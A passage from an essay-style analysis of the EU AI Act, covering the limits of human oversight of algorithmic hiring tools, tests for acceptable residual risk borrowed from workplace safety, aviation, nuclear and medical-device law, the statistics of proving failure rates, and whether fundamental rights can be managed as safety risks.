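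But the professionals often went against the grades. Even when one applicant's grade was two levels higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The paper therefore describes the result as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The professionals rejected a lot of advice, but they didn't single out the discriminatory advice. They earned no more with either system than others did without one.

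The paper also concludes that people overrode the fair system to suit their own prejudices, but its data support only part of this. The professionals' own preferences did influence their choices, but by about the same amount whether they used the fair system, the generic system or none. Oversight seems to have left the overseers' bias unchanged while also allowing the system's bias to affect decisions.

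People followed AI recommendations far more often in an experiment at the University of Washington. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds, first without advice and then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. The four qualified candidates in each round had equal credentials. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the 528 participants followed even a moderately biased system up to 90% of the time. Without advice, they chose across racial groups at equal rates, according to *BiasLab* (2026).

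The equal credentials may explain much of the difference between the two experiments. When four candidates are equally good, a recommendation is a convenient way to choose, and following it doesn't mean picking someone weaker. The professionals in Italy and Germany had other differences to consider, such as education and interview scores. Real shortlists probably contain both situations, but hiring for a warehouse job, with its many similar applicants, looks more like the Washington experiment. That is worrying because a small bias repeated across many near-ties can exclude many people without any single choice looking unreasonable.

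Both experiments also made oversight easier than it usually is. Participants saw every candidate, but a recruiter who reads only the top fifty CVs cannot correct errors further down the list.

### What earlier research found

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 policy documents, including 23 laws or bills. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, others relied on officials' discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice, and the strictest required "meaningful" oversight. Green found little evidence that people could perform the oversight that any of these policies required.

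Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often depart from risk scores, but mainly to detain people whose scores favored release, and often more harshly when the defendant is Black. The usual remedies don't seem to help much. In several studies, explanations made people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. These findings cast doubt on Article 14's provision that overseers should remain aware of automation bias.

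There is some evidence that human oversight can work. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Green's review mainly covers government and predates today's AI systems, but the newer hiring experiments had results similar to most of the older research.

Green's second objection is that if legislators believe a human check makes a bad algorithm acceptable, they will approve algorithms they should have rejected. When such an algorithm makes an error, the agency using it can blame the official who failed to catch the error, even though that official had no say in buying the software. Green would first require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could start using the algorithm.

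Part of this proposal could work under the AI Act without new legislation. Article 14 already requires effective oversight but doesn't say how to measure it. In airport security, software inserts images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags, and supervisors see how many the screeners catch. The provider of a ranking tool could likewise plant a hundred wrongly ranked CVs and measure how many the recruiters correct and how many good rankings they spoil. The results would supply *c* and *w* in the formula above.

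Gaudeul and colleagues also want organisations to monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and to give overseers clear rules on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the research, adds that decision-makers should see data on their own performance and possible biases. This is good advice, partly because participants complained that they never learned whether their choices had been right.

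### When the system is better than the overseer

Human oversight becomes harder to justify as AI systems improve, because reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs that they might wrongly overrule. For example, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports on a diagnostic system that worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

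The system is wrong on 17% of the hard cases. If one of these physicians oversaw it, a generous assumption is that they could correct 36% of those errors, the same rate as when working alone. That would raise the system's accuracy by about six percentage points, but the physician would cancel the gain by wrongly changing just 7.4% of the correct diagnoses. A physician who replaced the system's answer with their own at every disagreement would lower the accuracy to 36%.

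A real doctor would probably do better than that, because reviewing a proposed diagnosis and the reasons for it is easier than finding one from scratch, and specialists would know more than generalists about the hardest cases. The result also comes from a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that it did not establish what would happen to patients. A hospital study is planned. Still, lawmakers who require that a doctor be able to override such a system cannot assume that the overrides will make patients safer.

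One solution is to limit when the doctor overrides the system. The doctor could accept the diagnosis by default, but examine it closely when the system is uncertain, when the treatment is dangerous and irreversible, or when the patient has given the doctor information the system lacks. This would keep most of the system's accuracy, provided that the system is uncertain in the cases where it is likely to be wrong.

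### The case for keeping people in charge

The best arguments for human oversight hold even when people are no more accurate than the system. The simplest is that somebody must be able to stop it. Knight Capital's staff could not have checked each trade as fast as the software made it, but they could see that the firm was losing large sums, and they halted the software. Similarly, a recruiter who couldn't rank 4,000 applicants well could notice that a hiring tool had rejected everyone from one town. In this kind of oversight, people look for unusual patterns across many decisions, so summary figures and a working stop control matter more than having a person approve each output.

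Accountability is another reason. When an employer turns someone down, a person or organisation should have to answer for the decision and not simply blame the software's ranking. But Green's warning applies here. A recruiter with twenty seconds per CV and a manager who dislikes delays isn't really in control, and making that recruiter responsible would protect the employer and the provider without helping the applicant. Responsibility should lie mainly with those who chose the tool, set the workload and decided how many CVs anyone would read.

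The last argument is that people should be able to contest a decision. An applicant can tell a reviewer things the system never took into account. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw their main value as being able to consider someone's particular situation. Green also accepts that some decisions require human judgment about ethics and context, but he notes that a right to a later review puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom won't know how to exercise that right.

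The woman the tool ranked nine-hundredth could explain that she spent two years nursing a parent and kept up her professional training throughout. A reviewer who has already seen her score may read that as an excuse. It would help if the employer hid the score until the reviewer had read her CV and recorded a judgment. This small design change doesn't rely on the reviewer remembering a warning about automation bias.

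## How much remaining risk is acceptable

Suppose the provider of the ranking tool has redesigned it, added a check on shortlists and warned employers about career gaps, but the tool still wrongly denies 1 applicant in 200 an interview. Under Article 9(5), the provider may sell the tool only if this residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". The text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, applies this test to each hazard and to the system as a whole, but doesn't specify how to measure acceptability or who judges it.

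The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes three additions that Parliament wanted: risks would have to be "reasonably" judged acceptable, experts and outside stakeholders would take part where relevant, and providers would weigh protective measures against the system's benefits. The final Article 9 contains none of these, although it replaces "possible" with "technically feasible". Providers looking for a test of acceptable risk therefore have to borrow one from an older regime.

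### Britain's three regions of risk

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks by how likely they are to kill a given person in a year. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) describes three regions:

- **Unacceptable:** above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. The activity must change or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it.
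- **Tolerable:** between those limits and 1 in a million. The operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a rule known as ALARP.
- **Broadly acceptable:** below 1 in a million. HSE doesn't usually ask for more, unless a reasonably practicable improvement is available.

The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers because others impose the risk on the public for society's benefit. In practice, risks rarely reach the upper limits. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers and 1 in 13,000 farming and forestry workers in Britain died at work, both far below the limit for workers. Most of the framework's effect therefore comes from the ALARP duty in the middle region.

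HSE also looks at who bears a risk. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s, an average risk that is broadly acceptable. HSE still acted against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because their tenants, often young people, faced a greater danger. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing adventure activities, even though few people had died in them. Like these tenants, a job applicant depends on checks that somebody else pays for.

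### When a safety measure costs too much

Under ALARP, an operator has to answer two questions: what more could it do, and why hasn't it done it? Cost is a good answer to the second only if it is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The usual authority is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when a roadway collapsed. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the regulator wrote for chemical sites and has since withdrawn, turns the test into a ratio. The operator may refuse a measure only if:

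cost > *F* × value of the harm prevented

The factor *F* is at least 1 and rises as the risk approaches the unacceptable region. The guidance mentions a suggested maximum of 10 but says there is no agreement on how fast *F* should rise.

In an invented example, 50 workers each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and a new valve would halve that risk for 20 years. The valve would prevent 50 × 0.00005 × 20 = 0.05 deaths on average. At the guidance's 2008 value of £1.65 million per death prevented, the benefit is £82,500. The operator would have to pay up to £82,500 for the valve if *F* is 1, and up to £825,000 if *F* is 10.

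For the ranking tool, suppose €500,000 of extra work would save 100 interviews a year for five years, or €1,000 per interview. The ALARP test needs a value for a lost interview, and no regulator publishes one. If an interview gives someone a one-in-five chance of a job worth €5,000 more to them than their next best option, the interview is worth €1,000, and the provider would have to do the work even at *F* = 1. But like any total, this figure doesn't show who loses the interviews, and a provider can't simply pay to override someone's right not to suffer discrimination.

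### Targets for aircraft and reactors

Aviation has a much lower limit. In the United States, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours (10^-9 per hour), according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

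Nobody waits 10,000 years to see whether a reactor meets the benchmark. Engineers calculate the rate from events that are common enough to count. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators all fail to start once in 1,000 attempts, and its staff fail to restore power in time once in 10. The rate of core damage from this sequence is:

0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005 a year, or 1 in 200,000

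They repeat this for every sequence they can identify and add up the results. The method depends on good records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and on a realistic allowance for events that disable several of them at once.

### Weighing benefit against risk

Medical device law requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between the device's benefits and its risks, and that balance must be acceptable overall. It sets no single numerical limit on the remaining risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current. Lowering its power would prevent some burns, but below a certain level the unit no longer works, so the rule doesn't require lowering it that far.

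Whether manufacturers may also consider cost has been controversial. In 2010 the European Commission objected to an international standard that treated "as far as possible" much like ALARP, and a later version excluded economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then complained that they no longer knew when manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to put their cost analysis in a separate document. Companies probably still considered cost under the stricter wording, but it encouraged them to hide their reasoning from the people checking it.

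Article 9(5) could have the same effect if authorities interpret "technically feasible" literally, since providers can nearly always test on more data or add another filter. Two other paragraphs support a more moderate reading. Article 9(3) covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce, and Article 9(4) refers to an "appropriate balance" between measures. A provider can use these to argue that cost is relevant, but it has no guidance on how much weight cost should get.

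The medical rule is also harder to apply to hiring, because a patient who risks a burn also benefits from the operation, while the ranking tool saves the employer time and its mistakes harm the applicants. It would be fairer to compare the tool with whatever the employer would otherwise use. If unaided recruiters wrongly denied 1 applicant in 100 an interview, a tool that wrongly denied 1 in 200 would halve the harm. The tool could still leave women with career gaps worse off than before, so the provider would need to make the comparison for them separately.

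### What it takes to prove a failure rate

A numerical limit is useful only if somebody can show that a system meets it. Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* on every trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If this chance is below 5%, a failure rate as high as *p* is hard to reconcile with a clean test. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

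*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 trials without a failure, we can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. The table lists how many trials without a failure are needed to support a given limit on the failure rate, and how long a recruiter would need to check the results at three minutes per CV.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Checking time |
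|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 600 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 17,000 years, without breaks |

One failure in 30,000 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.6 in 10,000. To get back to the target, the tester would need to reach roughly 47,000 trials in total without another failure.

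Checking small groups takes more work. To show that the tool fails fewer than 1 in 1,000 women with career gaps, the provider needs 3,000 of their CVs. If these women make up 2% of applicants, a random sample would need 150,000 CVs to include that many. The provider could collect their CVs deliberately instead, but it would have to do the same for every other group it wanted to check.

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot show that software meets aviation's reliability target. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. The paper also examines a method that predicts reliability from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers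 fix bugs. For one test program, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Writing several versions of a program and letting them vote does not help either, because nobody can show that the versions fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, find that combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, supports stronger claims, but not claims of ultrahigh dependability. Aviation authorities avoid the problem by specifying how thoroughly a company must plan, review and test its code, instead of demanding a measured failure rate for software. The rules are strictest where a fault could bring down the aircraft.

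Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system handles only one input a day in real use but testers can run ten a second, they could test whether it meets even a very demanding target in about 16 months. This exception may not help much with the ranking tool. A computer can rank 30,000 CVs in minutes, but they also point out that testers must determine whether each answer is correct. For CVs this is slow, and two good recruiters may disagree about who deserved an interview.

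### Why the trials must resemble real use

The 3/*n* rule describes the failure rate only under the conditions of the test. Suppose the provider of the interview chatbot runs 30,000 interviews in German without one improper question, and concludes that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. It then sells the chatbot to an employer that conducts a tenth of its interviews in Maltese, where the chatbot asks an improper question once in 100 interviews. Even if it never fails in the other languages, the overall rate is:

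0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

That is ten times the rate the provider thought it had ruled out, although its arithmetic was correct. Running the same 300 interviews a hundred times each would be just as misleading, because the repeats add almost no information about other applicants.

The rule also assumes that the failure rate stays constant. A pump wears out at a fairly predictable pace, and engineers can replace it with an identical one. But an AI provider may update its model every few weeks, and each update can change how the software treats people whose CVs it previously handled well. Applicants change too, for instance by learning which phrases earn a high score. Some people may also deliberately search for inputs that make a system fail, and a low failure rate in ordinary use is of little help in predicting how soon they will find one.

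Risk is also hard to estimate without past cases. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on pumps and generators, but a developer whose new model can do things no earlier model could has no accident records for those abilities. For general-purpose systems, it is even unclear what to test, since users may ask for almost anything. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI risk management standards predate these systems and address narrow ones, and that experts have not reached a stable consensus on the new risks.

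Some narrow AI systems suit numerical limits. Software that matches a traveller's face to their passport does one task at a gate with fixed cameras and lighting, and testers can know for certain whether two photographs show the same person. A large airport may produce 30,000 trials in a day or two. Software that looks for tumours in mammograms also has a limited task, and later biopsies and cancer registries show most of what it missed. A lender eventually finds out which borrowers failed to repay, but never learns whether the people it rejected would have paid. The ranking tool has the same gap in its data, and its measure of success is much less clear than whether a loan was repaid.

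The AI Act doesn't distinguish between these cases. Because Article 9(8) requires test thresholds for every high-risk system, the provider of the ranking tool has to choose a number, whether or not its tests can support one. Choosing it in advance is still worthwhile, because it prevents the provider from waiting for the results and then declaring them good enough.

### Who should judge

Providers of hiring tools assess their own products, so the company that wants to sell a tool is the first to decide whether its remaining risk is acceptable. An authority may disagree later, but the law sets no figure, so the authority would have to explain why a remaining risk of, say, 1 in 200 is too high.

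Fraser and Bello y Villarino would base the judgement on reasonableness, as courts do in negligence cases. A court considers how likely and how severe the harm is, what precautions cost, and how much they make the activity less useful. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour would save many lives, for example, but no legislature imposes one. They argue that weighing these factors openly is more trustworthy than a strict rule that companies quietly evade. They suggest ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) as a compromise because it favours safety when the balance is uncertain.

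The paper acknowledges that such weighing is difficult even for judges, who do it after an accident and with both sides present. An engineer would have to do it before anyone has used the system, while working for a company that saves money by finding the risk acceptable. Defining good practice as what leading companies do doesn't solve this, because competition between them can lower the standard for everyone. The paper notes that Google announced it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to accept from AI so as not to fall behind OpenAI.

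In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) make the more basic criticism that the Act's draft treats AI as trustworthy once experts, mostly the developers' own, find its risks acceptable. In their view, an institution earns trust over time through repeated checks, communication and ways for people to hold it to account. People's trust can also be misplaced. In a Japanese study they review, more people trusted an AI-assisted nursing care plan when they heard that a human was involved. A company could exploit this by adding a human reviewer who has no effect on the result.

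The critics argue convincingly that those who judge whether a risk is acceptable have an interest in the outcome, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino largely agree. The claim that the Act draws a single line between acceptable and unacceptable AI is less convincing, because Article 9(2) requires providers to review risks throughout a system's life. But Article 9 doesn't require them to consult the people who bear those risks, such as job applicants. Evidence on what would earn public trust is limited. Laux and colleagues looked only at AI in public services, and none of the empirical studies in their review had participants from the EU.

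Britain set its limits through a more public process. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had chaired the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. HSE quotes him as writing that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

Britain's method of setting limits for dangerous chemicals at work, as HSE described it in 2001, may be an even better model. A scientific group first looked for a level of exposure with minimal risk to health. If it found none, a second committee, which included employers and employees, recommended a maximum after considering what good practice could achieve and at what cost. The public could comment before the limit took effect. For hiring tools, testers could likewise measure error rates for different groups, and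 a committee of employers, workers and job seekers could recommend the highest rates that the law should allow. Engineers would then answer only the technical questions, leaving the value judgement to people who don't profit from the result.

### Explicit limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues want developers of the most capable general-purpose models to state the likelihood and severity of harm they will accept. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define these by a model's capabilities, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network, rather than by likelihood and severity. Capabilities are easier to test than risk, but on their own they don't show how much danger remains.

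The paper therefore recommends using a risk threshold to set the capability threshold. Suppose a regulator accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model enables an attack that blacks out a city. Analysts guess that there is a 20% chance each year that a capable group will try, and a 10% chance that the model's safeguards fail to stop the group from using it. If *x* is the amount by which the model's help raises the group's chance of success, then:

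0.2 × *x* × 0.1 ≤ 0.001, so *x* ≤ 0.05

The developer would need stronger safeguards for any model that raised the chance of success by more than five percentage points. Without a limit set in advance, a company that has spent heavily on a model can easily persuade itself that the risk is tolerable. A common limit also helps developers see where extra safety work would do the most good and lets them replace safeguards that prove ineffective.

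The main objection is that the inputs are guesses. If the chance of an attempt is really 2%, the model could raise the chance of success by as much as 50 percentage points and still meet the limit. A developer that dislikes one risk estimate can also look for an analyst who will give a lower one. Koessler and colleagues accept both points and add that setting any limit requires hard choices about how to weigh harms against benefits and costs. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until estimates improve, and that regulators have the most legitimacy to set the thresholds.

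That seems right for rare catastrophes, but too cautious for hiring tools, whose mistakes are common enough to count. A regulator could cap the difference in wrongly denied interviews between men and women, and revise the cap as evidence accumulated. A cap alone would give providers no reason to improve once they had met it, which is why the British framework still applies the ALARP duty to risks below its upper limits. The provider of the ranking tool can answer the two ALARP questions even without a reliable failure rate. If it decides against having recruiters sample low-ranked CVs, for example, it should have to record why.

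## Fundamental rights treated as a safety matter

Lawmakers developed the usual tests for acceptable risk to prevent injury and property damage. The AI Act applies the same tests to fundamental rights, such as the rights to non-discrimination, privacy and a fair trial in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights" and to manage them all in one process. For the applicant-ranking tool, rights are the main concern, since a ranked list of names can't physically injure anyone.

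In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) traced much of the draft's wording to the EU's 2008 decision containing model clauses for product laws. The EU had few other options because it has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights. It relied mainly on Article 114 of its founding treaty, which lets it harmonise rules for the single market. In *The European Union's AI Act*, Smuha and Yeung warn that this legal basis may not cover AI in the public sector, which could expose parts of the Act to challenge in court.

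Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the result as a combination of product safety and rights protection that can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two traditions. Engineers have decades of experience with physical hazards, but methods for managing risks to rights are relatively immature, according to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025). Kaminski (2026) examines what follows from treating AI systems as products instead of bureaucratic processes. If the ranking tool is a product, the natural question is whether it met the requirements when the company sold it, rather than whether applicants get notice, reasons and a chance to reply, as it would be for a process.

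### The case against certifying rights

Smuha and Yeung doubt that safety methods can protect rights, as do Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. Their reasons combine into one argument:

1. Safety methods need harms that people can measure, add up and trade against benefits.
2. Rights belong to individuals, their meaning depends on context, and courts use legal tests to decide whether someone has violated them.
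3. Violations of rights are therefore not the kind of harm that safety methods can handle.
4. So a certificate that relies on those methods cannot show that a system respects rights.

A laboratory can measure how much lead comes off a painted toy brick, and the legal limit is the same across the EU. *The EU AI Act*, a post on the IACL-AIDC Blog, a constitutional law site, points out that product rules set such limits in advance, while courts work out the content of a right afterwards, as they decide cases. Smuha and Yeung call fundamental rights "in effect, political constructs" and seriously doubt that a general technical standard could ever measure them precisely.

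Researchers can help set a limit for lead by finding the dose at which it starts to damage health. Orwat and colleagues note that research can also identify what causes an AI system to discriminate, but cannot determine how much discrimination is acceptable.

Adding up risks to rights across a population raises a different problem. In a Finnish case that Orwat and colleagues describe, a tribunal objected to a lender's automated credit decisions partly because statistics about other people were an inadequate basis for judging one applicant. The applicant's claim to fair treatment did not depend on how well the lender treated everyone else. Orwat and colleagues go further and argue that accepting a rights risk for some percentage of the population denies those people equal moral worth.

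A state can accept an error rate without regarding the people it harms as worth less. Every state runs criminal courts knowing that they will convict some innocent people, but each wrongful conviction is still wrong, and the person can appeal. A tolerated error rate becomes objectionable when someone uses it to dismiss an individual's complaint, for instance by telling a woman whose application was rejected that the tool discriminates against only a few applicants in a thousand.

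Some rights don't allow harm to be traded against benefit. Human dignity is inviolable under the Charter, so an employer could not justify humiliating applicants by showing that it saved recruiters time.

### Measuring fairness in the ranking tool

The right to non-discrimination seems the easiest to measure, so it is a good test of the first premise. Suppose a hiring tool screens 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B for similar jobs, and 50% of group A and 20% of group B are suitable. In both groups, the tool selects 80% of the suitable people, and 80% of those it selects are suitable. By these two measures, it treats the groups equally.

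Group A has 500 suitable applicants and 500 unsuitable ones. The tool selects 400 of the suitable applicants, and they make up 80% of everyone it selects from the group. It therefore selects 500 people in total, including 100 who are unsuitable, so it wrongly selects 20% of the group's unsuitable applicants.

Group B has 200 suitable applicants, of whom the tool finds 160. It therefore selects 200 people, including 40 who are unsuitable. Group B has 800 unsuitable applicants, so the tool wrongly selects only 5% of them. In general:

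share of unsuitable applicants wrongly selected = *s* / (1 − *s*) × *f* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

Here *s* is the share of the group that is suitable, *f* the share of suitable people the tool finds, and *r* the share of selected people who are suitable. With *f* and *r* both at 0.8 in each group, only the first term differs. It is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so the error rate is four times as high in A. No programmer can remove this gap while keeping *f* and *r* equal across the groups, unless the groups have the same share of suitable people or the tool never selects an unsuitable one.

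The provider can make other rates equal, but every option has a cost:

| Rate to equalise | One way to do it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable people wrongly selected, at 20% | Select 160 unsuitable people from B instead of 40 | Only half of those selected from B are suitable |
| Unsuitable people wrongly selected, at 5% | Select 100 suitable and 25 unsuitable people from A | The tool finds only 20% of the suitable people in A |
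| All applicants selected, at 35% | Select 350 people from each group | At least 150 suitable people in A miss out, and at least 150 of those selected from B are unsuitable |

Which rate matters most depends on how selection affects people. In hiring, an unsuitable person who gets an interview benefits, though perhaps at the expense of a better candidate. If the same figures came from a tool that predicts reoffending, the wrongly selected people would be those it labelled dangerous who would never have reoffended. Many people would then consider the fourfold gap the tool's worst flaw. Orwat and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where doctors usually worry most about missing a disease, and criminal law, where courts worry most about convicting the innocent.

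The law limits the choice of rate but doesn't determine it. The tool selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B, and a court might treat that difference as indirect discrimination unless the employer could justify the selection method. But if the provider closed the gap by setting a lower pass mark for group B, that could also be unlawful, because EU law allows such preferences only to a limited extent. Whoever chooses the rate, whether a provider, a standards committee or a legislature, is making a legal and moral choice that can't be settled by arithmetic.

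The figures also depend on someone's judgement of who is "suitable". If that judgement comes from managers who marked candidates down for career gaps, the 20% for group B partly measures the managers' prejudice. A tool that reproduced their judgements could have equal measured rates and still discriminate.

Harm to fundamental rights can sometimes be measured. Statistics may be the only way to discover that a hiring tool rejects women with career gaps far more often than other applicants. But a difference in error rates counts as discrimination only after a legal judgement about the groups, the job and the alternatives, whereas a crushed hand is an injury whichever statistic an engineer uses.

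### Rights with no obvious unit

Other rights are much harder to quantify. Orwat and colleagues discuss two measures of privacy: k-anonymity, which checks that each person's record looks the same as those of at least *k* − 1 others, and differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. Both concern anonymity and confidentiality, but privacy law also protects people's control over their information and their freedom to develop their own identity. A ranking tool could keep its training data perfectly anonymous and still infer from a CV that an applicant has young children.

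The fairness of a trial is even harder to quantify. Suppose an AI system helps a judge research the law and cites the right precedent 98% of the time. That figure is useful, but it doesn't show whether the defendant could find out what the system had suggested and argue against it.

Orwat and colleagues warn that assessors may ignore whatever they can't quantify, including the option of not using AI at all. Article 9(3) may make this worse because it covers only risks that can reasonably be reduced, and Smuha and Yeung point out that providers could take this as permission to ignore all others. They suggest reading it in light of the Act's aims instead, so that a system with an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce may not go on sale. That reading is much better for applicants, but providers have an obvious interest in the first one.

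### How courts already balance rights

Defenders of the Act can reply that courts weigh most rights against other interests every day. Article 52 of the Charter permits a limit on a right only if it has a basis in law, respects the essence of the right, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. Discrimination law asks similar questions of an employer whose neutral-looking practice puts one group at a disadvantage. For the ranking tool's treatment of career gaps, they would be roughly these:

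- **Aim.** Does the employer have a legitimate reason to rank applicants? It has 4,000 applications for 30 posts, so it does.
- **Suitability.** Do career gaps help to predict who will do the job well? If the tool has only learned past managers' habits, the defence fails here.
- **Necessity.** Would another method work as well with less harm? A short job-related test might.
- **Proportionality.** If no such method exists, is the benefit large enough to justify the harm to the women affected?

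The proportionality test weighs harm against benefit, but it doesn't simply add them up. If a job-related test would work as well as the ranking, the employer fails the third question, however much time the ranking saves. Proportionality resembles the ALARP question of what more an operator could do, and *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes using the two together to decide which remaining risks are acceptable.

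Gil Gasiola, Cen and Zufall argue in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) that legislators did this kind of balancing when they drew up the risk classes. Legislators first weighed the potential harm to rights against a system's purpose, which is why the Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons. They then weighed the benefit of regulating against the burden on companies and authorities. Gil Gasiola and colleagues consider quantifying risk compatible with protecting rights in this framework, provided that assessors put severity first.

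Gil Gasiola and colleagues also warn of "risk hacking", where providers who may choose how to calculate these risks could pick a method that makes their system look safe. The EU has published no specific method, and providers benefit from a lower risk class. With the ranking tool, a provider could report the two equal rates of 80% and leave out the fourfold gap.

Orwat and colleagues accept that most rights can be balanced, but note that legislatures and the highest courts normally do it. Under the AI Act, private companies do much of this balancing, though they have an interest in the outcome and don't have to hear from applicants. The proportionality reply therefore rebuts the claim that rights can never be traded off, but doesn't address the objection to companies deciding the trade-offs.

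### Prevention and the data-protection precedent

Another reply is that prevention does more good than litigation. Someone who suspects discrimination has to discover that software was involved, obtain evidence and pay for a lawyer, and by then the job has gone to someone else. Suppose a tool unlawfully denies 200 women an interview each year and 1 in 50 brings a claim. Courts would hear four cases, but correcting the tool before release could protect all 200 women. Despite their doubts about measurement, Orwat and colleagues regard the difficulty of detecting and repairing such harm as one of the main justifications for acting in advance.

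Bias testing can reduce the number of rights violations without proving that there are none, just as a guard on a press reduces injuries without proving that nobody will be hurt. Critics of certifying rights are right that a certificate proves little about any one applicant, so it should not be treated as legal clearance, but the testing is still worth doing. The CE mark gives an employer no immunity from a discrimination claim, though there is a danger that employers, and perhaps judges, will assume that it does.

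EU data-protection law treated threats to people's rights as risks before the AI Act did. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to carry out an impact assessment before they process personal data in ways likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Gil Gasiola and colleagues point out that the GDPR also refers to the likelihood and severity of such risks.

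The precedent shows that legislators can impose such a duty, but not that the duty protects anyone. In a legal opinion on the draft AI Act, AWO (2023) concluded that neither these data-protection assessments nor Article 9 required a comprehensive advance assessment of risks to fundamental rights. Organisations don't always have to carry out a data-protection assessment. AWO's opinion supported adding a separate duty, which became Article 27.

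### The assessment under Article 27

The provider of the ranking tool can test it on thousands of CVs but doesn't know who will apply to a particular employer or how far down the list the recruiters will read. Article 27 therefore requires certain deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system.

Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment for every Annex III area except critical infrastructure. All deployers must carry one out for credit scoring and for pricing life or health insurance. A city council that uses software to rank applicants for office jobs would need an assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same software would not, even if it rejected a hundred times as many people. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes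 those with the duty as "a narrow class of deployers". Parliament had wanted the assessments for high-risk systems generally, according to Smuha and Yeung.

The council's assessment would have to cover six things:

- how it will use the tool in its hiring process;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the tool is likely to affect;
- which specific risks of harm those groups face, given what the provider has disclosed;
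- how people will oversee the tool;
- what the council will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The deployer must send the assessment's results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when the facts change. In similar cases, it may reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. This saves work, but if a provider gave every customer the same document, the assessment could fail to capture local conditions, as it is supposed to do.

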